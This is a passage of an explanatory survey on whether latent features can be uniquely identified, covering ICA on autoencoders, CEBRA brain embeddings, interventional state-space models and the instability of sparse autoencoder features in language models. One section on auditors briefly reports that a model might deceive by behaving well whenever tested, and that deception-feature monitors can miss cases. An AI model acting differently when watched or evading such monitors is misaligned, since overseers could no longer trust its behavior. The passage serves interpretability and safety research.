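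To test the theorem, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits, with different random starts, and varied how much the decoders could distort distances. The pairs agreed more closely when the distortion was smaller, as the theorem predicts.

They then used ICA to remove the remaining rotation. They prove that if independent fits are approximately equal up to a linear transformation, then after whitening and ICA the fits are approximately equal up to order and sign. The theorem does not require the true factors to be independent. Here ICA is a rule for picking the same axes in every fit, much as varimax is in factor analysis. The rule only works if the distribution of the representation is not rotationally symmetric.

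In practice, ICA removed only part of the difference between networks. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch was 0.219 of the latent space's diameter after the best reordering and 0.150 after the best rotation. ICA reduced it to 0.202, which is 25% of the improvement from the best reordering to the best rotation. The figure was 40% for a pair of image classifiers and 59% for a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. However, finding the best rotation requires comparing the two networks directly, whereas ICA works on each network separately.

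### From agreement to truth

Nelson and colleagues need further assumptions to prove that the learned factors are also the true ones. The true factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the autoencoder must reconstruct the data perfectly. The crucial assumption is that the process that generated the data also nearly preserves distances.

In one example, a white square slides across a dark picture. A small step to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so equal changes in position cause equal changes in the picture. If the square's size also varies, the same step changes more pixels for a large square than for a small one, so this condition holds only approximately, within a limited range of sizes and positions.

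If the true process does not preserve distances, the networks can agree and still be wrong. Suppose two independent, uniformly distributed abilities pass through the twist, and we record the two outputs as our measurements. Autoencoders whose decoders preserve distances would reconstruct the measurements perfectly and agree with one another up to a rigid transformation, but no rigid transformation undoes the twist. ICA would generally choose the same axes each time, and these would not match the abilities. Nelson and colleagues say the distance condition is hard to test even for the network. Testing it for the true process would require knowing the true factors.

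Nelson and colleagues checked the result on four image data sets with known factors by applying ICA to the latent space of ordinary autoencoders. One score measures how far each learned coordinate encodes a single true factor. ICA raised its average from 0.39 to 0.65, while three methods designed for disentanglement scored between 0.54 and 0.59. On images of a real robot, however, ICA scored 0.44 and the best rival scored 0.51. These are best-case results, because the protocol uses the true factors to choose the training settings. A researcher who didn't know the true factors would face the same problem as Locatello and colleagues, who found no reliable way to choose a good model.

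Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Biologists alter a gene in some of the cells and look for the effect, but the images also differ between laboratories, microscopes and experiments. The researchers trained a classifier to tell altered cells from unaltered ones and tested it on plates of cells it had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the classifier scored 0.663 with the original representation, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after whitening and ICA, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a random rotation in place of the ICA rotation, it scored 0.679.

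The random rotation is a good control because it keeps the same information. The classifier uses decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, so it does better if single coordinates line up with the gene's effect. ICA beat the random rotation for all six genes, by 0.02 to 0.04. This is modest evidence that ICA's axes are more meaningful than arbitrary ones, and it comes from knowing which cells had an altered gene, not from agreement between fits.

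## What do labels, human judges and interventions add?

The biologists' record of which cells had an altered gene is an outside label. A label can also be a diagnosis, an animal's behavior or the picture on a screen. If researchers don't use the label to fit the model, it acts as a response variable for part of the model. Outside evidence can also come from people who judge whether the factors make sense, and from experiments that change the hidden quantities. These experiments can determine the coordinates even when nobody has measured the factors.

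### What decoding a label shows

Suppose the pupils who sat the arithmetic and word-problem exams also take a separate reading test. The score is reading ability s₂ plus luck with variance 0.25. The analyst fits the factor model to the exam marks alone and then uses the factors to predict the test score by linear regression. (To keep things simple, suppose the exam marks contain no luck, so the analyst can work out the factors exactly.)

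The original factors, numerical ability and reading, explain 80% of the variance in the test score. The rotated factors, general ability t₁ and carelessness t₂, also explain 80%, because s₂ = (t₁ + t₂)/√2 and the regression can give weight to both. The analyst could have rejected both versions if they had explained close to 0%, but a high percentage doesn't help to choose between them.

The test score's correlations with the individual factors are 0.89 for s₂, 0 for s₁, and 0.63 for both t₁ and t₂. These correlations favor the original axes only if a reading test follows a single factor. If general ability and carelessness were the real factors, the score would depend on both, and the correlations would be the same. Careless pupils would then do better at reading, which is hard to believe, so the analyst can reject this interpretation. But this judgment relies on knowledge of reading tests,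 and researchers rarely know as much about the hidden states of a brain.

Even when a label marks one axis, it does little to determine the others. With ten factors, fixing one axis still leaves 36 of the 45 angles of rotation free.

Flexible decoders are even less informative about coordinates. A k-nearest-neighbor decoder predicts a case's label from the labels of the k most similar cases. Given enough cases, it would still work on factors after the distance-dependent twist, because the twist keeps close neighbors close.

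### When the label shapes the factors

Neuroscientists often use a label in the fitting itself. Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023) introduced a widely used method for this, CEBRA, in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*. It trains a neural network to turn the neural activity at each moment into a point in a space with a few dimensions, called an embedding. The training works as follows:

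1. Pick a reference moment from the recording.
2. Pick a "positive" moment that should resemble it. In the label-guided version this is a moment with a similar label, such as one when the animal was in nearly the same place. In the time-only version it is a moment shortly before or after.
3. Pick n "negative" moments, usually at random.
4. Adjust the network so that the reference point moves towards the positive point and away from the negative ones.

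The loss measures how well the network distinguishes the positive moment from the negative ones. A network that has learned nothing has a loss of about log n.

Schneider and colleagues applied CEBRA to recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation, while rats ran back and forth on a 1.6-meter track. They trained it on position and running direction, and a nearest-neighbor decoder then predicted a rat's position from the embedding with a median error of 5.8 cm. With shuffled labels, the error was 44.7 cm.

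These errors come from trials that the network had not seen, so overfitting does not explain the result, which is good evidence that the neurons carry information about position. But it doesn't show that the brain arranges its activity by position, because the training arranged the points that way. Suppose each 10 cm of track produced its own pattern of activity, and the patterns for neighboring stretches were no more alike than those for distant ones. A flexible network could still learn which pattern belongs to which stretch and lay the stretches out in order, and the plot would show the same smooth path.

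The shuffled labels don't rule this out, since shuffling destroys any link between activity and position, however the brain organizes it. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that if the user trains CEBRA on the variable to be decoded, it "identifies" that variable up to an affine transformation, because the user also chooses how to sample the pairs.

The same problem affects the simulated test in the CEBRA paper. A label c between 0 and 2π set the average position of a two-dimensional hidden state, and by the paper's formulas c accounts for about 90% of the variance in each hidden coordinate. It is therefore not surprising that label-guided CEBRA recovered the state better than two common methods that receive no labels. CEBRA also did better than pi-VAE, which is a fairer comparison because pi-VAE uses the label too.

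Comparing the losses of different labels can mislead too. Schneider and colleagues used the loss to choose the best-fitting label, and found that position plus direction fitted better than either alone. But by their formula, the lowest possible loss depends on the label. If the positive moment only has to share the running direction, about half of all moments qualify, and the loss can fall at most log 2 = 0.69 below log n. If it has to share one of ten equally common stretches of track, the loss can fall up to log 10 = 2.30 below log n. A more detailed label can therefore reach a lower loss even if the neurons encode both labels equally well.

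The time-only version gives a better test because it never receives the position. Its points formed a loop similar to the position-guided version's. The loop fits earlier findings that hippocampal activity differs between leftward and rightward runs. A decoder also predicted position more accurately from its output than from the outputs of other unsupervised methods. The loop is fairly reliable, since two well-trained CEBRA models should differ only by a linear transformation, and an invertible one can't open or close a loop.

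Agreement between animals is harder to interpret. To compare two rats, Schneider and colleagues averaged each rat's embedding points at every position on the track and used linear regression to predict one rat's averages from the other's. In the label-guided version, the same position labels shaped both embeddings, so the labels themselves produced some of the agreement.

Using labels to fit a model does less harm when researchers compare groups whose models they fit the same way. *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease* describes CEBRA models trained on the stimulus, on the mouse's choice, or without labels, for both healthy and affected mice. Any structure that the labels add is then present in both groups, but a difference in decoding would still not show how neural activity is organized in either group.

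How researchers split the data also matters. *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* reports two tests of how well behavior can be decoded from CEBRA embeddings, first with a random 70–30 split and then across animals. Neighboring moments of a recording are similar, so with a random split, many test moments have a near copy in the training data. The test across animals avoids this.

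### Asking people

Many factors have no label. For example, nobody has measured how much of a newspaper article is "about" each theme that a topic model finds. Researchers used to read the most probable words of each topic and decide whether they made sense. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang et al., 2009) measured this with large studies of human judges.

In their word-intrusion task, as Mayhew (2013) describes it in slides on the paper, the researcher picks a topic at random, takes its five most probable words and adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. Someone then tries to find the intruder among the six shuffled words. For example, most people would pick "mortgage" from *league, striker, mortgage, referee, penalty, goal*. If the topic's words have nothing in common, people can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right. If eight people guess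 independently, six or more will find the intruder in only about one in 2,300 such topics, so even a small panel can recognize a coherent topic.

Chang et al. used paid online workers to judge three types of topic model. They found that models with better held-out likelihood may infer topics that are less meaningful to people.

Word intrusion measures whether a topic is coherent, not whether it helped produce the articles. It also tests only five of the topic's words, though most of the topic's probability can be spread over thousands of others. When several sets of factors fit equally well, choosing the one that people find clearest is similar to choosing a rotation by varimax, with human preference as the criterion. A panel of teachers would probably accept "general ability" and "carelessness in calculation" as factors even if the real ones were numerical ability and reading.

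A language model can replace the human judges, which makes it practical to test every topic. The score then depends on the model's judgments of coherence, which may share errors with the topics because language models and topic models both learn from which words tend to occur together. It is worth having people judge a sample of the topics too, but their agreement with the language model would only validate it as a judge, not the topics themselves.

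### Why resetting a hidden state helps

Models that describe the data equally well can have the same decoding and coherence scores but predict different effects of an intervention, as the explanations of the mood diary did for the drug. Suppose now that the drug resets one hidden state to zero on the second day, but nobody knows which one. The slow and fast states start at 1 as before, so the ratings without the drug would be 1.4 and 1.06.

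| Explanation | Hidden states | Ratings on days 2 and 3 if the drug resets the first state | Ratings if it resets the second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate states | s; f | 0.5; 0.25 | 0.9; 0.81 |
| The fast state lowers mood | m; f | 0; −0.2 | 1.4; 1.26 |
| The slow state raises mood | s; m | 1.4; 0.7 | 0; 0.36 |
| Two states suppress each other | a; b | 0; 0.08 | 1.4; 0.98 |

The eight pairs of ratings all differ from one another, so the patient's response would show which of these explanations is right and which state the drug acts on. Real ratings contain random shocks, so in practice telling the pairs apart would take many doses.

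The interventional state-space model (iSSM) of Nejatbakhsh and Wang applies this idea to recordings from brains that researchers stimulate. In its general form, the hidden state follows

z′ = m ⊙ g(z) + Bu + w

Here u specifies which stimulation channel is active and how strongly, and the learned matrix B describes which hidden states each channel reaches. The function g gives the dynamics without stimulation, and in Nejatbakhsh and Wang's version it is the linear function Az. ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The mask m is 0 for every state that the stimulus reaches and 1 for the others. This makes the stimulation a hard intervention, meaning that the past no longer influences a stimulated state, which takes its value from the stimulus plus noise.

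In an iSSM, the mask marking which states an intervention resets fixes the coordinate axes. Knowing the inputs to an ordinary state-space model, z′ = Az + Bu + w, does not fix them, because a change of coordinates T only turns B into TB and changes the other matrices to match. To see how a reset fixes them, suppose the two mood states are separate and the drug resets f. In the coordinates a and b of the mutual-suppression version, the next values are then 0.45(a − b) and −0.45(a − b). An iSSM requires each state either to lose its dependence on the past or to follow its usual rule, which for a is 0.7a − 0.2b. Here a and b do neither, so these coordinates do not fit the model.

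Tolle and colleagues derive the general result in one line of algebra. If two models fit equally well and a matrix M relates their states, then the entry of M that links state i of one model to state j of the other must be zero whenever a stimulus resets one of those states but not the other.

### Which interventions are enough

If the experiment includes, for every pair of hidden states, an intervention that reaches exactly one of the two, the states are identifiable up to order, scale and shift. If every channel that reaches state 1 also reaches state 2, the data can separate these two states from the others but may not separate them from each other.

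The condition can be met with fewer channels than states. Two channels are enough for three states if one reaches states 1 and 2 and the other reaches states 2 and 3, because each state then has its own pattern of being reached or not. Since k channels allow 2ᵏ patterns, four well-chosen channels could separate 12 states, though an experimenter who doesn't know the states can't plan such a design in advance.

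The kind of intervention also affects what can be identified. *Representation Learning for Extrapolation in Perturbation Modeling* (2025) proves that, when perturbations only shift the average of the hidden variables, enough varied perturbations make the representation identifiable up to a rotation or reflection. This is enough to predict the effects of new combinations, which is the paper's purpose, because shifts add up in the same way in any rotated coordinates, but it is not enough to interpret single factors.

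Nejatbakhsh and Wang's theorem also assumes that the measurements are a continuous, piecewise linear function of the states, that different states give different noise-free measurements, and, loosely, that each state depends on some earlier state. Without that dependence, cutting a state off from its past would not visibly change it. Tolle and colleagues allow smooth functions and curved dynamics. They also drop the last assumption, because it is enough to have the dependence on the current state that their theorem without interventions requires.

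### Tests with known hidden states

Nejatbakhsh and Wang simulated two explanations of motor cortex activity, rotation and a dynamic attractor, that recordings alone could not distinguish. Stimulation pushes the system off its usual path, which reveals how it behaves elsewhere. They stress that such data are not enough without a model that treats the stimulus as an intervention. In simulations of working memory, their interventional state-space model (iSSM) recovered both the hidden states and the connections between them.

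Linear dynamics can't describe everything a brain does. Tolle and colleagues tested linear and nonlinear iSSMs on the Van der Pol oscillator, a system with a curved, repeating cycle. After matching, the nonlinear model's predicted hidden states had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true ones, compared with 0.55 for the linear model, which turned the cycle into a spiral.

They then returned to the three theories of decision-making. Both models recovered the leaky system and the line attractor from simulated data with interventions. In the third system, the nonlinear model recovered both resting points, but the linear model merged them into one because no linear system can have two isolated resting points. The linear model therefore got the mechanism wrong even though its data included the right interventions.

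Tolle and colleagues varied the number of interventions on the system with two resting points from none to about 600, and the accuracy of the nonlinear model's hidden states rose from near chance to near perfect. Pulses of varied strength helped much more than pulses of one fixed strength, and irregular timing also helped. Across these runs, the models reconstructed the recordings almost perfectly even when their hidden states were wrong. Rollout accuracy, however, closely followed hidden-state accuracy, so it is a useful check on real data if the interventions separate the states.

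The guarantee also depends on how completely the stimulus overrides the hidden state. Tolle and colleagues varied this from a full reset to a push added to the usual dynamics. With full resets, the iSSM's hidden states had a correlation of 0.98 with the true states. Accuracy fell gradually as the resets became weaker and was poor for pure pushes. A more flexible model that could represent every kind of intervention in the test never recovered the states nearly as well, as expected, since it lacked the restriction that fixes the axes.

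In one simulation, the nonlinear model's accuracy was 0.97 when training set small entries of B to zero, which makes each channel affect only a few states, and 0.74 without that step. In simulations the researchers know that B has few large entries, but in a brain that is an additional assumption.

### Recordings from mice, a macaque and a patient

Nejatbakhsh and Wang fitted the iSSM to recordings from mice doing a memory task while researchers used light to stimulate groups of neurons. The iSSM predicted responses to new interventions better than an ordinary state-space model did. Its hidden states also differed between correct and incorrect trials, which checks them against an outside label.

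Tolle and colleagues compared a nonlinear and a linear model on recordings from the prefrontal cortex of one macaque, with 96 electrodes, 12 stimulation sites, and about 685 trials each with and without stimulation. The nonlinear model predicted held-out trials better, and its advantage in rollouts was largest under stimulation. A second dataset came from one epilepsy patient, with 99 channels and 50 stimulation sites. The hardest test used a site left out of training, where the nonlinear model's rollouts had an average correlation of 0.71 with the recordings, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. This site was only 3.5 mm from one used in training, so the test involved little extrapolation. The theory does not cover unseen sites, and Tolle and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

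Better predictions of new responses are good evidence for nonlinear dynamics, but they don't show that individual hidden states are right. That depends on the pairs condition, which requires that for each pair of states, some channel reaches exactly one of them. This held for 93.3% of pairs in the macaque and 44.3% in the patient, which leaves more than half of the patient's 300 pairs without an intervention to separate them. Tolle and colleagues could only estimate these percentages from the fitted B, so they assume that the fitted B is correct.

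Real stimulation may also fail to reset the hidden states. An electrode sends current into tissue, and the affected neurons may contribute to several hidden states at once, whereas an engineer can set a feature inside a language model to any value. Nejatbakhsh and Wang leave interventions on neurons, rather than on hidden states, for future work. Tolle and colleagues name silencing neurons with light and the dynamic clamp, which controls a cell electrically, as methods that plausibly come close to a full reset. The guarantee also covers only the states that the system visited during the recordings.

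Tolle and colleagues also compared the predictions of the patient's fitted model with doctors' labels of which contacts were in epileptic tissue. They had kept these labels out of training, so the check isn't circular. They simulated stimulation at 77 pairs of neighboring contacts, 33 of which nobody had stimulated. The nonlinear model predicted larger and longer-lasting responses for the epileptic pairs, as doctors would expect, while the linear model predicted no difference. But the check comes from one patient, and many of the sites lie far from any real stimulation. It also can't distinguish between coordinate systems for the hidden states, because the response summed over all channels is the same in each.

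## How much of this applies to sparse autoencoders in language models?

Researchers who study language models can record every number inside the network exactly and set any of them to any value, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. But they still don't know which hidden quantities the network uses, and their main tool for finding out, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is an unsupervised latent-variable model.

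A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, the activation vector, which it updates layer by layer. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the list has 768 numbers, and single numbers rarely have one clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model represents many more concepts than it has numbers. Each concept gets its own direction in the 768-dimensional space, and only a few concepts are present at any one token. An SAE tries to find these directions:

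z = σ(Wx + c)
x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The columns of D are the learned directions, called the dictionary, and z holds the coefficient of each direction. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero; in a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps only the k largest. A direction together with its coefficient is called a feature, and a feature fires when its coefficient is not zero. Classic training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σzⱼ, where the second term, the L1 penalty, favors small coefficients.

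This is the factor analysis equation with different assumptions about the factors. D replaces the loadings A, z replaces the factors s, and the reconstruction error replaces the noise. Factor analysis assumes Gaussian factors, ICA assumes independent ones, and an SAE assumes sparse ones. Up to constants, the classic loss is the negative log of the joint probability of x and z when the noise is Gaussian and the factors follow an exponential distribution. SAEs also have many more factors than measurements. An SAE for GPT-2 might have 16,384 features, so it has the same problem as the example with three speakers and two microphones, on a much larger scale.

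Nobody has a list of the concepts that GPT-2 uses, so there is no ground truth to compare an SAE's features with. Researchers usually rank SAEs by explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures, and then ask whether the features make sense to people.

### What auditors want from the features

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behavior, such as trying to provoke bad answers, are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deception. A model might behave well whenever it is being tested, which is one reason to study its internals. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose describe an ambitious version of this approach, in which researchers list all of a model's features and then check a claim such as "a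 model will never lie".

Suppose an auditor finds a feature that fires on deceptive text and monitors it while the model is in use. This works only if the feature fires whenever the model represents deception. Barez and colleagues describe a known failure called feature absorption. A feature for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over part of the S feature's direction. A deception feature could have similar gaps. And if another training run would have produced a different list of features, the auditor can't conclude much from failing to find a deception feature.

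### Training the same autoencoder twice

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the small language model Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as the same feature if both their dictionary directions and their encoder directions (the rows of W) had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features had a counterpart in the other SAE. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

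They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in each SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight, so the nine SAEs contain roughly 100,000 features that appear in only one of them. Some of these looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well where it would fire. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words.

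In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often the features of one of them, the anchor, reappeared in the other 95. They matched features using dictionary directions only. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%.

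The 75% is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the results are not directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, and they used larger dictionaries, which they found agree less.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable features matter by switching features off at random. They switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features fire less often. Losing the unstable features still barely changed the reconstruction or the language model's next-word predictions, while losing the stable ones did much more damage. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns in the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones.

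The unstable features still have structure. Their directions lie close to a subspace with fewer dimensions than the one the stable features occupy, and the subspace found in one run also fits the unstable features from other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run picks different axes within the same subspace, which would be the rotation problem of factor analysis confined to part of the space.

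Gerasimov and colleagues checked that features sharing a plane could cause instability by simulating 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in random directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This makes sense because when several features in the plane fire together, their sum also lies in the plane, and a few other directions there can produce the same sum. The simulation shows that this mechanism can cause instability but, as they acknowledge, not that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

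### The most important features can be the least reproducible

These results support the reply to Paulo and Belrose that the features that matter are the ones that recur, but Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an exception among the most important features. They measured each feature's importance by how much worse the language model predicted text after they removed the feature from the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

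At certain tokens, a few numbers in a language model's activation vector become enormous. Because of these massive activations, 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along one direction. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct this direction with one feature or with several tilted features whose components in other directions cancel. For example, if the first coordinate is the dominant direction, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activation (10, 0) with one feature or as the sum of (5, 1) and (5, −1) from two features.

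| Features used | Coefficients | Their sum | Total of the coefficients | Left after removing the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | (10, 0) | 10 | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | 6.25 each | (10, 0) | 12.5 | (5, −3.75) |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) | 8.33 each | (10, 0) | 16.7 | (5, −6.67) |

All three reconstructions are perfect, and TopK SAE training does not favor any of them, so the set of features it learns depends on the random seed. The tilted features look very important because removing one leaves a large sideways error. Delisle and Tan found that removing only the sideways part of the top features caused 88–100% of the damage. Researchers who pick features by importance, as is common, would therefore mostly study artifacts of the random seed.

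Judging by the fourth column, a penalty on the size of the coefficients favors the first row, so it is a possible remedy. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Tilted features still made up 73% of the top 50, but most of them now matched. Delisle and Tan's own remedy is to remove the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

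After the correction, the most important features are also the most reproducible, as the reply claims. But only 44–68% of features recurred across whole dictionaries, so most of the instability has some other cause.

Massive activations also distort explained variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but a single dominant direction held all but about 0.11% of it, and the SAEs did not explain a third of that remainder.

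### More data, fewer features

If SAEs disagree because they have seen too little data, more data should make them agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so it levels off long before the features settle, much like the plateau in held-out likelihood that Genkin and Engel found for neural landscapes.

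Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, SAEs trained on part of the data and SAEs trained on all of it converge to the same features as the data grow. One condition is that all the best solutions contain the same features up to order, so the theorem assumes identifiability. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, as one would expect if some of the instability does not come from a lack of data. Poor optimization could also explain the remaining 8%, and Paulo and Belrose attribute instability to the many local optima of the loss.

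Feature stability depends on the SAE's settings as well as the data. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable when 64 features could fire at once (k = 64), about 56% when k was 128, and almost none when k was 256. Nobody knows the right k for a real model, so the analyst's choice partly determines whether the features look reproducible. The paper also reports that six statistics from a single run can predict which features are stable. A randomly chosen stable feature ranked above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time, so these statistics could reduce the need to train many SAEs.

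Other changes to training also raise agreement across seeds, but they can reduce the variance explained or the number of working features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with the L1 penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but they explained 83% of the variance at a similar sparsity, against 89% for TopK. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for a very small language model. The share of surviving features that strictly matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAEs they examined most closely, the penalty also cut the number of surviving features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of matching features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn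 similar ones, but they did not test this.

### Do matching features do the same thing?

The usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is far above chance in hundreds of dimensions, but two directions with that similarity are still about 45° apart, and their features may fire on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of removing matched features. Li studied vision models, which turn an image into one vector per patch, rather than language models. Li removed each feature, separately removed its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the two changes in the model's final output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original feature.

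Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. So the matches are real, but in every setting the features in many pairs do not have the same effect.

Li also gives a formula for the same error measured at the layer where the features act:

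error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how similarly the two features fire, and r is the ratio of their strengths. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². To keep it within 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51 even if they fire at exactly the same places. Studies that count features as shared at a similarity of 0.7 therefore include many pairs that are not interchangeable. On the first set of test images, this layer-level error wrongly predicted the result of the full test for at most 1.3% of the pairs, so researchers can use it as a screen that takes little compute.

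### One dictionary, several codes

Even if every run learned the same dictionary, the coefficients could differ. Suppose the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71), and that two features may fire at once. The activation (2, 1) then equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + 1.41d₃. Both codes are exact and equally sparse, so one SAE could activate feature 2 where another activates feature 3.

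Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses every feature has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different features on some inputs. An auditor who treats a feature's activation as an alarm could therefore get different alarms from two SAEs with identical dictionaries.

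The codes are unique if the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property, a condition from signal processing:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Under this condition, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. If two codes z and z′ give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0. If δ is below 1 and the left-hand inequality also covers differences between codes, it implies that z = z′. In the example, the difference (1, 1, −1.41) has a squared length of 4, but the dictionary maps it to the zero vector and so fails the condition.

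Nobody can check the full condition for a real SAE, because one with 4,096 features, 40 of which fire at a time, has about 10⁹⁶ possible combinations. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations of features that fire on real pairs of inputs. They prove that if two SAEs meet this weaker condition, their features occur in varied enough combinations, and their reconstruction error is small, then the two have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to order and sign. The remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does, so the theorem gives statistical but not structural identifiability.

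Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) modifies a TopK SAE by allowing negative coefficients, so one direction can represent a concept and its opposite, and by adding a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the isometry condition. One version also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code in five steps. The table gives the reconstruction error and two measures of agreement between seeds: the average similarity of matched directions and the overlap between the sets of features that fire.

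| Data | Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of firing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Simulated | iSAE, five-step encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK with negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE, one-step encoder | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
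| Pythia-160M | iSAE, five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On simulated data, the full version is almost perfectly reproducible. On a real language model, it reconstructs best but agrees least between runs, and allowing negative coefficients improves agreement most. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimization, but another possibility is that real activations don't follow the sparse linear model that generated the simulated ones. The errors on Pythia-160M are also far from zero, so the theorem guarantees little there.

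Barez and colleagues describe another approach, in which researchers change the language model instead. Some fine-tune the model together with the SAE and force the dictionary's directions to be nearly perpendicular, so that each activation has a unique code. An auditor then learns about the changed model, which is useful only if people will use that model.

### Simulated features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 true features with random directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, which sets its sparsity limit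 per batch of tokens instead of per token, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

Features in real models vary widely in frequency. When frequencies were unequal, all four types of sparse autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others only 7–9%. The features they found were almost all among the most common. This matters for auditing because the behavior an auditor worries about is likely to be rare.

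Cross-seed agreement would not have revealed this difference between TopK and BatchTopK. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found almost identical stability for the two, with 52% of features stable and 10% unstable in both. The comparison is loose because the data differ, but it suggests that stability is a poor guide to which type of SAE recovers the true features.

In Korznikov and colleagues' simulation, the true features fire independently, unlike real concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic simulation with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to fire together, and others fire only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". None of the five types of SAE they tested recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own,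 came closest to the true features but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one after another, improved their reconstruction without learning the true features.

In both simulations, activations are sparse sums of directions, which is the assumption behind SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their simulation as a minimum test, and as with the light tunnel, failing it is more informative than passing it.

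### Autoencoders with random weights

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE trained on a real model can score when it has learned very little. They trained three restricted versions. The first kept its dictionary directions at their random starting values, and the second did the same with its encoder weights. The third, which they call soft-frozen, let the directions move but kept each one at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start.

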